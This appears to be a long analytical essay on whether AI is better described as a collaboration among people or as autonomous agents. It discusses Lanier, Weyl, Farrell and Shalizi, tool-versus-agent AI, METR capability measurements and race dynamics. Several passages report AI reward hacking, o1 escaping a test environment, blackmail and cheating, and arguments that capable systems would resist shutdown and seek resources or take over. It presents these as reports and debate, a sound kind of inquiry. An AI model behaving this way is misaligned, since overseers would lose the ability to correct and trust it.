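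Raw computing capacity is weak evidence of whether AI depends on human data. A pocket calculator does long division better than a human brain, even though the brain can perform far more operations, and a warehouse full of H100 chips does nothing useful until someone has trained a model to run on them.

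## Is AI better described as a collaboration among people?

In the WIRED essay, Lanier and Weyl described AI as the work of many people mainly to criticise the usual description of it as a machine that learns. They and others have since tried to develop that remark into an account of what AI systems are. Lanier gave his version in *Oy, A.I.* (2023), an essay for the Jewish magazine Tablet, soon after ChatGPT had made language models familiar. He called AI a "mystification" of a new kind of social collaboration.

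Lanier made the argument more fully that April in *There Is No A.I.*, published in The New Yorker. He compares OpenAI's GPT-4 to a far larger Wikipedia whose contents have been "mashed together using statistics", and an image generator to an image search that can combine the pictures it finds. People wrote all the text and supplied all the images. Lanier thinks the innovation is that engineers have learned to guide the mashing well enough to get usable results. He also thinks that how we describe AI has practical effects, and told UnHerd that treating it as an alien intelligence "has a way of paralysing us".

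Lanier was still making the case in 2026. *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (Brown University, 2026) covers an April lecture in which he complained that people talk about AI "as a thing" that did this or that. In May he was a guest on Neil deGrasse Tyson's StarTalk, in an episode titled *There Is No AI Really (It's Just People)* (transcribed by Pangambam S, 2026). A columnist for TechCentral.ie took his point to be that the technology is real but we have chosen the wrong story about it.

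The comparison with Wikipedia is right about where the material comes from but misleading about how people contribute it. Wikipedia's editors know they are writing an encyclopedia, and they can see, dispute and undo each other's changes. Someone who posted a recipe in 2009 and someone who reviewed a lawnmower in 2015 did not work together, and neither agreed to help make a chatbot. Lanier himself complains that nobody asked them. The paid labellers do take part knowingly, but "compilation" describes most of the text more accurately than "collaboration".

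### Models as institutions

The comparison works better with institutions whose members never meet. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Science, 2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and two colleagues group language and image models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy. A cultural or social technology, in their sense, lets people use what others have learned or coordinates what people do.

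Farrell and colleagues model this on the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of prices. If a flood closes a tin mine, the price of tin rises, and a can factory on another continent starts using less of it, although its manager has never heard of the flood. The price condenses a great deal of information into one number and loses nearly all the detail. A language model condenses text in a similar way, and people can then query and rearrange the result. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants through a machine. They think people see a character in the chatbot because they find large systems hard to think about and make up agents to represent them, as storytellers did with Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

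Unlike Lanier and Weyl, Farrell and colleagues concede that they see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day find things out for itself, since human brains do. They deny only that large models are such systems, or that more data and computing power will make them so. Their view is therefore compatible with AGI arriving eventually, and it does not support the claim that replacing people is a mirage.

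Farrell and colleagues' claims about large models have dated quickly. They list the abilities that make people intelligent agents: perceiving and acting on a changing world, building models of it, revising those models as evidence comes in, and designing new goals. They wrote that large models are no more like that than library card catalogues were. The AI agents that Anthropic set to work on faults in other models in 2026 ran experiments and changed their approach in response to the results. People chose the goal, so the ability to design new goals is still mostly missing, but a card catalogue has none of the other abilities either. Farrell and colleagues could reply that an agent is more than a model, because programmers have also given it tools and a way to keep going. Their claim about models would then hold, but it would no longer cover many of the products people argue about.

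### Can there be a bureaucracy without people?

Farrell and one of his co-authors, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, took the idea further the following year. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, say that anyone who expects large models to grow into agents with motives of their own is making a "category error". The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published the essay, gave it a subtitle that says AGI does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". Their argument has six steps:

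1. People can't take in the full detail of the world, so they settle for solutions that are good enough. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon called this satisficing.
2. Large societies therefore depend on "coarse-grainings", simplified pictures of something complicated, such as prices, census categories and the inflation rate.
3. Every coarse-graining leaves something out, and the omissions help some people and hurt others.
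4. A language model is a coarse-graining of an enormous body of text, so it leaves things out too.
5. Government agencies have to serve several goals that have no common measure, so no design is best for all of them.
6. Adding AI to an agency will therefore solve some problems, worsen others and create new ones. It won't remove the political work of choosing between goals.

Their example of the third step is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago, where dealers sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Suppose the top grade required a quality of 60 out of 100, and one farmer delivered grain at 70 and another at 50. The owner of the grain elevator could pay the second farmer the lower price, mix the two loads, and sell everything as top grade. Farmers knew they were losing money but had trouble explaining how, because the system looked purely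 technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect that people disadvantaged by an AI system will find it even harder to explain how, since the details a model discards may not correspond to anything people have a word for.

Farrell and Shalizi disagree with writers who think the main fault of a bureaucracy is that its lower ranks don't carry out the wishes of the people at the top, and who expect AGI to fix this. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, a post on his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell says this thinking helped inspire Elon Musk's project to cut back US federal agencies, though he says there were many other causes. Farrell and Shalizi argue that obedience can keep a government from seeing its problems. In Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, the central authorities took crops that the provinces couldn't spare, and more than 30 million people starved. A government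 that trains its models to avoid awkward subjects, as Chinese developers do with the Tiananmen Square massacre, may make it harder for its own officials to notice trouble.

The fifth step is the most important. For example, suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 500 are fraudulent. Its software has a strict setting, which catches 400 of the frauds but also refuses 600 honest people, and a lenient setting, which catches 250 and refuses 100. The strict setting stops 150 more frauds and refuses 500 more honest people. However intelligent the software is, it can't determine whether that is worth it until somebody decides how bad each kind of mistake is. A much better program might catch 480 frauds and refuse 120 honest people on the strict setting, or catch 420 and refuse 20 on the lenient one. Somebody still has to choose, but the difference is now only 60 frauds and 100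 honest people, so the choice matters less.

Farrell and Shalizi are therefore right that AGI would not end politics, but their subtitle suggests a stronger claim. Human officials have no common measure for these goals either, so they satisfice, and a machine could do the same. If a legislature set the trade-offs once a year and machines did everything else, the office would have no human staff. Citizens might not accept this, and the legislature might no longer be able to find out what was happening inside the office. These are good objections to the plan, but they don't make it impossible.

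### What would each description lead us to expect?

Either description can be made to fit almost anything a model does, so it is more useful to compare what each predicts when only the human contribution or only the machine's work changes. If a model is mainly a compilation of people's work, removing everything written about a subject should remove its ability in that subject, and new abilities should require new contributors. If it is mainly a machine that reasons, more practice or more time on a problem should improve its answers even if nobody contributes anything further.

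DeepSeek's R1-Zero gives some support to both answers. It got much better at contest mathematics through practice, without new human solutions to imitate, which is hard to explain as better compilation of people's work. But the practice could work only because the model had already been trained on a lot of mathematics written by people.

Problems that no person had solved are a harder case for the compilation view. The obvious example is the Riemann hypothesis, since Lean's community has certified the proof that Alpöge found with Claude. If a model were only a bigger Wikipedia, it could have described the hypothesis and the failed attempts to prove it, but it could not have produced a proof, because Wikipedia contains only proofs that someone has already found.

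Farrell and colleagues' version handles this better, because markets also produce information that nobody had, such as the right price of tin, which no trader knows before trading starts. But a market does this by collecting decisions from people who are trading at the time, and the price stops changing when they stop. The number theorists whose work Claude drew on had finished their part years earlier, and some of them were dead. Only the mathematician who guided Claude was responding to the work as it happened. The others supplied earlier results, but Claude did the long stretch of work between those results and the new one.

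Brown University summarises Lanier as saying that AI can help make discoveries "only if people remember" that it is composed of human insight. As a causal claim, this is wrong, because a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of what anyone believes about its origins. Lanier may have meant that people will choose better projects if they remember this, which is possible but much harder to test.

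The two descriptions also suggest different patterns of mistakes. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. This is a sensible prediction for a summary of text, and it fits the way rare facts disappear first when models train on their own output. It fits the wider pattern of 2026 less well. People have written far more about office work than about analytic number theory, but the best models prove new theorems and still fall short of what Epoch AI expects from its own employees. Whether a computer can check the answer is a better predictor of this pattern than how much people have written about the subject. A defender of the compilation view can reply that much of what an office worker knows, such as which client hates phone calls, has never been in any document. The prediction may therefore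 hold for the particular facts a task requires, even though it fails for how often a topic comes up.

### Weyl's superintelligences

Weyl accepts the word "superintelligence" but applies it to groups of people. In a talk at Harvard on 19 November 2025, which the Harvard Gazette covered in *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that "corporations, democracies, religions, cultures" already do things that individual humans cannot. By his account, superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, and AI is another way of mapping and extending human relationships.

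He gave the example of kaizen, the system of continual small improvements that Japanese manufacturers adopted after the Second World War. Nobody could teach every line worker everything about making a car, so managers had to guess which facts about the wider process would be most useful to each worker. With those facts, workers could improve their own step. Farrell and Shalizi would call this selection of facts a good coarse-graining.

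Weyl also stressed common knowledge, which is what everyone knows that everyone else knows. In Hans Christian Andersen's story, each person in the crowd can see that the emperor is naked, but they can't act on it together until a child laughs aloud. The Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here—and It's Social* (2025) reports his worry that governments and social media are destroying common knowledge, and that AI systems trained on what people post as this happens will inherit the resulting instability.

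Weyl claims that separating digital systems from people makes them dangerous, "because they don't have the feedback to maintain homeostasis", and also less useful. Homeostasis is how a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar steady. He is right that a system without feedback drifts, but the feedback need not come from people. An automatic insulin pump keeps a sleeping patient's blood sugar steady by reading a sensor. Weyl also asked his audience to think of superintelligence in terms of James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, in which living things and their environment regulate the planet together. If Lovelock was right, they did so for billions of years before people existed. Weyl's claim holds best for systems meant to reflect what people want, since only people can supply that information.

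Calling a corporation a superintelligence also depends on an unusual definition. At Harvard, Weyl said that it matters more whether a system monitors itself and responds according to its internal logic than whether it completes a task as a person would. Companies trying to build AGI define it by the tasks it can do. So when Weyl says superintelligence is already here and an AI executive says it is a few years away, they may not disagree about any facts.

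Weyl calls markets and bureaucracies superintelligent, but not all of his allies use the word this way. In Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell quotes a 2010 essay in which Shalizi argued that the Singularity had already happened and was called the industrial revolution. Shalizi described markets and bureaucracies as vast systems that are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence, yet ceaselessly calculating". Both Weyl and Shalizi still use these institutions to make AI seem less like a new creature.

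### How clever is a corporation?

People were comparing AI with corporations long before Weyl's talk. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in BuzzFeed that the runaway AI Silicon Valley fears, which pursues one goal and ignores everything else, is a portrait of capitalism. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied on his blog Slate Star Codex in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted the likeness, since companies and hypothetical AIs both pursue goals that differ from what people value, but he rejected using it as evidence about AI. He pointed out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, yet nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and so there will never be any others.

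One of his readers objected that Chiang was writing about the danger of capitalism, so he didn't need to prove anything about machines. That is a fair defence of Chiang, and Weyl could make a similar one, since he can say that corporations are superintelligent without denying that a machine could be. But under this defence, the comparison gives no reason to doubt that AGI is possible.

A more detailed reply is that corporations aren't superintelligent in the sense that worries or excites people about AI. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped found, distinguishes tasks that many people can share from tasks they can't. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have done little better than enter its strongest player.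 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a team that anyone could join over the internet. The article argues that corporate strategy is more like Go than designing airliners, and that companies are usually worse at it than their cleverest employee.

In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, estimated how much a team's best idea improves as the team grows. He assumed that the quality of one person's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and that a team asks everyone for an idea and keeps the best. Then the best idea from ten people averages about 131, from a hundred people 150, and from a thousand 165. (Miles gave lower figures, around 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand, but they don't match the standard deviation he stated.) Each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before, and the best idea from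 all eight billion people on Earth would average only about 228.

Miles pointed out that even this is generous to the team. It assumes that people's ideas are independent, although colleagues tend to think alike, and that managers can recognise the best idea when they hear it. As an example of an idea they would miss, he gave the 37th move of the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A professional commentator took the move for a mistake, but it turned out to be close to decisive. If a member of a committee of Go players had suggested it, the others would probably have voted it down.

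In another respect the model underestimates the team, because nobody in it improves on anyone else's idea. People in real groups do build on each other's ideas, and over centuries this has produced calculus, vaccines and computers, none of which one person could have developed from nothing. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a preliminary survey, suggests that groups often outperform individuals of similar average intelligence. That supports Weyl, although a group can outperform its average member much more easily than its best one.

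Speed is a clearer difference. Miles compares a corporation to sending a computer disk by post, which delivers a huge amount of data, but slowly. If a decision needs six people's approval and each takes a day, it takes six days, even if the company makes a thousand such decisions a week. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* makes the same point with the example that no number of people could write an operating system in one minute. The article uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between systems that are superintelligent through speed, through numbers or through the quality of their thinking, and argues that corporations come close only through numbers. Its test of quality is whether ten thousand average physicists could have invented general relativity without Einstein. Its answer is that they would probably have failed, which is plausible but unprovable.

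To keep the comparison simple, Miles assumed that corporations don't use AI. That was reasonable when he made the video, but companies now use AI for much of their work. A company entering a Go tournament today would let a program choose the moves, so the skill of its best human player would no longer limit its performance. Weyl could welcome this as a case of people and machines doing better together than people alone. But if the improvement comes from the machine, it is evidence that the machine has an ability the old corporation lacked.

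Arbital also mentions that a corporation consists of people with their own lives and consciences, who may refuse to do what would be best for the company. Even a tobacco company would have trouble finding staff for a plan that would kill its own employees. A machine that did the same work alone would have no employees to refuse. This difference helps Weyl more than his argument about homeostasis does.

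### Two descriptions of one system

Both descriptions could still be true. A judge's ruling is made largely of earlier rulings by people the judge never met, and a legal historian can trace each part to its source. The ruling is also the judge's own decision in a case that no earlier court had heard, so it would be wrong to credit only the precedents or only the judge.

Part of AlphaGo had learned from games between human players, and it estimated the chance that a person would play the program's famous move at about one in ten thousand. If AlphaGo had only summarized those players, it would almost never have made the move. It chose the move by searching ahead and using what it had learned from playing against itself.

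Researchers can partly measure how much of a system's behaviour comes from people's work. Farrell and Shalizi note that someone with access to a model and its training text can trace an output back to individual sources. Researchers they cite do this by estimating how the output would change if a given text were added to the training data or removed from it. A cover letter should trace back to many other cover letters, while a new proof should trace back to textbooks and papers for its methods. But some of the skill in combining those methods would come from computer-graded practice that no author wrote. The share that comes from people's work can therefore differ between tasks and shift as developers change how they train their models.

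The descriptions conflict only when someone offers one as a replacement for the other, as Lanier does with the title *There Is No A.I.* and Farrell and colleagues do when they say that models are not agents but social technologies. Which one is more useful depends on the question. A publisher negotiating a licence needs to know whose writing a model learned from. A hospital considering letting a program adjust patients' doses needs to know what the program will do with a patient unlike any in the records, which it can't learn from a list of the people who wrote the training data. If the program gives someone the wrong dose, investigators will want to look for the texts, labels and scoring guides that led to the error, and to run the program on new cases to see when it recurs.

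## Would autonomous systems be built whatever they were called?

Someone who expects superhuman machines could accept Lanier's description of AI as a collaboration among people without changing any forecasts. If a program can run a company or break into a power station's computers, it can do so whether people think of it as a creature or as a collaboration. Lanier's best-known reply is a thought experiment about drones.

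### The killer drone

In his 2014 essay, Lanier imagines that somebody finds a way to 3D-print a small, cheap drone that can kill a person. In one version, teenagers or terrorists print large numbers of them and kill people at random. In the other, a self-directed program takes over the printers and does the same. Lanier thinks the difference hardly matters, because the harm comes from the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world. Society therefore has to control the drones whoever or whatever launches them. He describes focusing on the program as "a massive misdirection", and adds that no algorithm of the time was good enough to run such a campaign.

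Lanier is right that some remedies, such as restricting the explosive in the drones, would help in both versions. But he assumes that the program and the teenagers carry out the same attacks, which leaves out what intelligence would change. If the police jam the drones' radio signals, the teenagers may need months to find a way around it. A program that plans better than the police would find one sooner. In Lanier's second story, the program already gets hold of the printers by itself. If it can acquire one actuator, taking that one away doesn't end the problem.

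The institute where Yudkowsky worked, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied four days later with *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). In a note, MIRI compared Lanier's view to the idea that people dominate the planet because of their actuators rather than their intelligence. Chimpanzees have hands much like ours and are stronger, yet their survival depends on what people decide. Weyl could answer that people gained this position through language and institutions rather than individual cleverness. But a program can use those too, since it can read, send emails and pay people to act for it.

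Kevin Kelly had written on Edge that AIs had not yet made a decision their creators regretted. MIRI pointed to Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose software sent out a flood of unintended orders in August 2012 and lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. The software had permission to trade but controlled no drones or robot arms, so an ordinary network connection can be enough of an actuator to cause harm. However, the software was not clever. Engineers had failed to update one of the firm's eight servers, which still had old code on it. That fits Lanier's view that the trouble usually comes from how people install and supervise a program.

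### Danger without malice

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also replied on Edge that month. He agreed that many arguments for worrying about AI were bad, including those that rely on Moore's law or on a machine suddenly becoming conscious and evil. He worried instead about machines that make very good decisions while pursuing an objective that leaves out something people care about. If the objective includes only some of the quantities that affect the results, a system that optimises it will often push the others to extreme values.

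Suppose a courier company uses a program to maximise deliveries in a ten-hour shift, and each driver makes 20 deliveries an hour. With *r* hours of rest, a driver makes 20 × (10 − *r*) deliveries. The formula has no term for exhaustion or accidents, so the best value of *r* is zero. A weak program that tries only small changes might cut an hour's break to fifty minutes, and the drivers' complaints would alert the manager. A stronger program that searches every possible schedule would immediately remove all rest. Making the program better at its job therefore makes the drivers' day worse until somebody corrects the formula.

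A manager can easily correct a scheduling program. But Russell also claimed that a sufficiently capable system would try to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both help it finish its task. MIRI used the same argument against the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thought that people who fear AI project an aggressive male psychology onto it. MIRI agreed with Pinker that intelligence does not come with any particular goal, but argued that even a machine whose only goal was to calculate more digits of pi would calculate more of them if it had more computers and nobody could switch it off.

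Neither argument depends on the machine being conscious, so Lanier would still have to answer both even if he kept computers outside his circle of empathy. They also don't rely on the exponential curves he criticised Kurzweil for using. MIRI said that it did not expect human-level AI soon, and cited a survey in which the median leading AI scientist gave it a 10 percent chance by 2024 and 50 percent by 2050. Its staff thought even those dates were somewhat early.

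The evidence was the weaker part of the case in 2014. Nobody had built a machine that resisted correction, and Russell and MIRI were reasoning about an idealised system that pursues one objective without limit. Researchers have since seen the first part of the problem, systems exploiting flaws in their objectives, many times. The reward hacking that DeepSeek ran into, for example, is the same problem as Russell's courier program, though the company could still stop the training.

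Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares take the argument furthest in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that training produces a machine whose preferences its makers can't predict, and that such a machine, once powerful enough, would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They also think engineers get only one attempt, because they can test a safety method only on machines too weak to defeat humanity, but it has to work on the first machine that is strong enough.

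Some people who expect full autonomy reject all of this. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is by the founders of Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy. They point out that the faults Yudkowsky and Soares cite as signs of alien motives, such as blackmail, cheating and praise for Hitler, are distinctly human. They also doubt that there will be a sharp line between harmless and unstoppable machines. Microsoft, they say, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and AI systems will spend time in the same middle range, where engineers can find and fix problems. They call Yudkowsky and Soares's method closer to theology than to science. Lanier made nearly the same charge earlier, though they think he is wrong about autonomy.

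Lanier made a similar point about human faults when he told UnHerd in 2023 that the proper explanation for a chatbot's strange behavior is that it was parodying a soap opera or some fan fiction. That explanation may help an engineer find the cause, but a program that imitates a poisoner is as dangerous as one with alien reasons for poisoning people. The point about a middle period is stronger, though how reassuring it is depends on how long that period lasts.

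Lanier doesn't deny the danger. "I'm not anti-doomist," he said in the same interview, and he thought people could "confuse ourselves into extinction with our own code". But he had refused to sign that year's open letter calling for a pause in AI development, because it treated AI as an alien entity and he couldn't see how anyone would regulate such a thing. He preferred to compare AI with the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 Max, which led to two crashes that killed hundreds of people. He blamed how Boeing sold the software, trained pilots and withheld information, not the software's basic function.

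Pilots who knew about the system would have had a better chance. But the design was also at fault, since the software relied on a single sensor. In both crashes that sensor was wrong, and the software kept pushing the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. Lanier also said that people would have to believe too much in the software's intelligence before it could destroy them. The Knight Capital case suggests that this condition is too strict, because the firm's trading program could do harm once managers let it trade, whether or not they thought it was intelligent.

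### From tools to agents

If the danger comes from letting software act, the obvious precaution is to have it only advise people. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building advanced AI this way, as a tool. His model was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide whether to follow it. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the result. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in most software, so people could benefit from the calculation without the risk of letting the software act on it.

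The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued against this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. His first argument is economic and uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much one slow step limits a whole process. Suppose a bank's program spends ten minutes on a loan application and an employee then spends ten minutes checking it. A program a hundred times faster would cut the total from 20 minutes to 10.1, making the process almost twice as fast. If the bank also stopped the checking, the process would take six seconds and be 200 times as fast. The bank therefore loses more by keeping the employee as the program improves.

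Speed would not justify this if the employee caught expensive mistakes. Gwern answers this objection with the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players let the computer propose moves and chose among them. Gwern says that by about 2007 human errors, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and that people now mostly prepare the computer's openings. But human checkers become useless soonest in activities like chess, which have exact rules and a clear result.

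Gwern's second argument is that a program that can act also learns better. It can decide which examples to study, how long to think about each question and when to run an experiment or look something up. The program that finds a cutoff quickly by choosing its own examples is a small case of this. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can never be worse than a tool, because it could always choose only to report its conclusions, as a tool does. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough experience to know when that choice is best, and people worry that agents won't know this.

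Language models only partly fit the argument. They got most of their knowledge by predicting fixed text, which involves no action. Gwern calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". But companies later used it to improve the models' reasoning, and gave them web browsers, code editors and the ability to run programs. The models began as tools and became agents, which is the direction he predicted.

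*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that companies may not be able to choose whether their systems are autonomous. Training a model to succeed at hard tasks tends to make it more persistent, whatever its makers want. OpenAI's o1, for example, got out of a broken test environment and repaired it to finish the test. The supplement also says that companies are trying to make agents because customers want them.

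Weyl would object that a system cut off from people becomes less useful as well as less safe, so a company that sells one should lose customers. This may keep people involved where customers can tell the difference, but a borrower who gets a loan in six seconds can't see whether a careful employee would have refused it. Gwern allows that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to autonomous systems or stop it in some places, but he expects the pressure for it to remain.

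### Has competition already decided the outcome?

*The future of AI is already written*, by the founders of Mechanize (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), drops that qualification and argues that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. It doesn't name Lanier or Weyl, but it rejects as mistaken the hope that machines will assist and collaborate with workers. A company with a thousand cleaning robots can clean a thousand rooms at once without anyone there, so it will outcompete a company that gives its cleaners better vacuums, because each cleaner can still clean only one room at a time.

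Barnett and colleagues argue from history that inventors often arrive at the same thing independently. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Spanish who reached Mexico in 1519 found a society that had developed irrigation, currency, cotton cloth and tax officials without any contact with Europe. Barnett and colleagues conclude that inventors discover technologies more than they choose them.

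The examples of aluminium and the telephone show that when an invention becomes possible and many people want it, someone will soon make it. They can't show that people make everything that becomes possible, because a list of inventions leaves out whatever nobody built. Craftsmen in Mexico, for example, put wheels on small clay figures, but nobody there built carts, probably because they had no horses or oxen to pull them and so no incentive to build them. If incentives decide what people build, then a law or treaty that changes the incentives can change the result.

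In reply to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can push useful technologies ahead of dangerous ones. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit thinks that a better-coordinated civilisation could choose its path, and that the essay denies people can act together at all. A self-described technodeterminist complains in *Water Above the Ocean* that the essay argues at length that automation will come but spends barely a paragraph and a half on whether the result will be good. That criticism is fair even if the forecast is correct.

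### What agents could do in 2026

This theory would matter little if autonomous systems did not work. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures how well models work on their own by timing skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then giving a model the same tasks. The model's "time horizon" is how long people take on tasks that it completes successfully half the time.

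Suppose a model's chance of success is 1/(1 + *t*/*h*), where *t* is the time the task takes a human and *h* is the model's horizon. (METR also estimates how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.) With a horizon of 12 hours, the model completes half of the 12-hour tasks, 80 percent of the 3-hour tasks and a third of the 24-hour tasks. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that anyone can leave the model alone for 12 hours and trust the result.

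METR estimated a time horizon of twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released early in 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a forecaster at METR, explains how much this surprised her. In January, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, she predicted that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The new model reached half that figure within weeks. But METR had few tasks long enough to test it properly, so the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

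Statisticians have also found problems with the unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, length made little difference to their difficulty for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the effect of errors in METR's human times. A plausible error could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which would put the 12-hour model anywhere from about 5 hours to 28. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent, so the speed of improvement is better established than the level reached.

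That speed is high. Cotra says time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. That multiplies the horizon by eight in a year, compared with a little under four at Cotra's rate.

In November METR published a new set of measurements, including much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these measurements are also getting harder to make. According to Newsroom America, the exponential improvement continued for some abilities, but the models did worse where answers can't be checked automatically. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments,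 and when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Hall and Myers found a similar weakness in how models choose research questions.

METR also tried to measure how much AI speeds up its own development. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

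Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that the acceleration was "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the same document. Anthropic's choice not to round that figure up to 2 suggests it wasn't trying to exaggerate.

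If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves far more than twofold, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve partly because companies use more computing power to train them, so doubling the overall pace requires finding better methods perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of labour times computing power, then doubling the rate without extra computing power takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises this range to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first.

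Anthropic's staff told METR that they felt about twelve times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. But people judge their own productivity badly. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers thought that AI had made them 20 percent faster, when it had made them 19 percent slower. The models are far better now, and Cotra didn't rely only on the staff's reports, but those reports add little support for her figure.

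The implications for the next few years are less clear. Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he had thought, but distinguishes this from an "intelligence explosion", in which progress keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. An explosion would require each improvement in the models to lead to a larger one even when computing power stays the same. Researchers might run short of computing power for experiments, and he calls the explosion "far from inevitable".

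These measurements are strong evidence that autonomous operation is more than a way of talking, but weaker evidence that somebody would have built such agents under any name. OpenAI and Anthropic set out to build highly capable, general AI, and they raised money from people who believed they could. Nobody can test what engineers would have built over the past twenty years if they had never heard of AGI. The incentives Gwern describes would probably have produced agents for trading and programming anyway, but perhaps later, and perhaps without anyone trying to put every skill into one system.

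### Can anyone decide not to?

Companies' beliefs about what their rivals will do can determine whether they race. Suppose two companies each choose whether to build a dangerous system or wait. Each values the outcome at 10 if both wait, 8 if it builds alone, 3 if both build and 0 if it waits while the other builds. If a company thinks the other will wait with probability *p*, the expected value of waiting is 10*p* and that of building is 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so waiting is better when *p* is above 0.6. If both companies read a persuasive essay arguing that everyone will build, *p* could fall from 0.7 to 0.5, and both would then build even though each would prefer that both waited.

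If the value of building alone is changed to 12, each company does better by building, no matter what it expects the other to do, and only an enforceable agreement will stop them. Barnett and colleagues think AI is like this, because they expect any country that gives it up to fall far behind. Someone who fears what Yudkowsky fears would put a very low value on building alone. The disagreement about danger therefore affects the disagreement about inevitability, although people often argue about them separately.

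History gives some support to both sides. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to halt certain experiments in genetic engineering, and the experiments stopped until scientists had agreed on safety rules. The technology still went ahead, but more slowly and under supervision. Countries have banned human cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a person. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

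Barnett and colleagues answer most of these cases by arguing that only technologies with quick, overwhelming benefits are irresistible. They say people can give up nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, and cloning because it would take decades to bring any advantage. The distinction is reasonable, and they admit that cloning looks like a real exception. But if they set aside each restrained technology as too weak to count, their theory starts to resemble the unfalsifiable kind they criticise in Yudkowsky and Soares. Their best case, nuclear weapons, also shows that people who can't prevent an invention can still limit how many countries have it.

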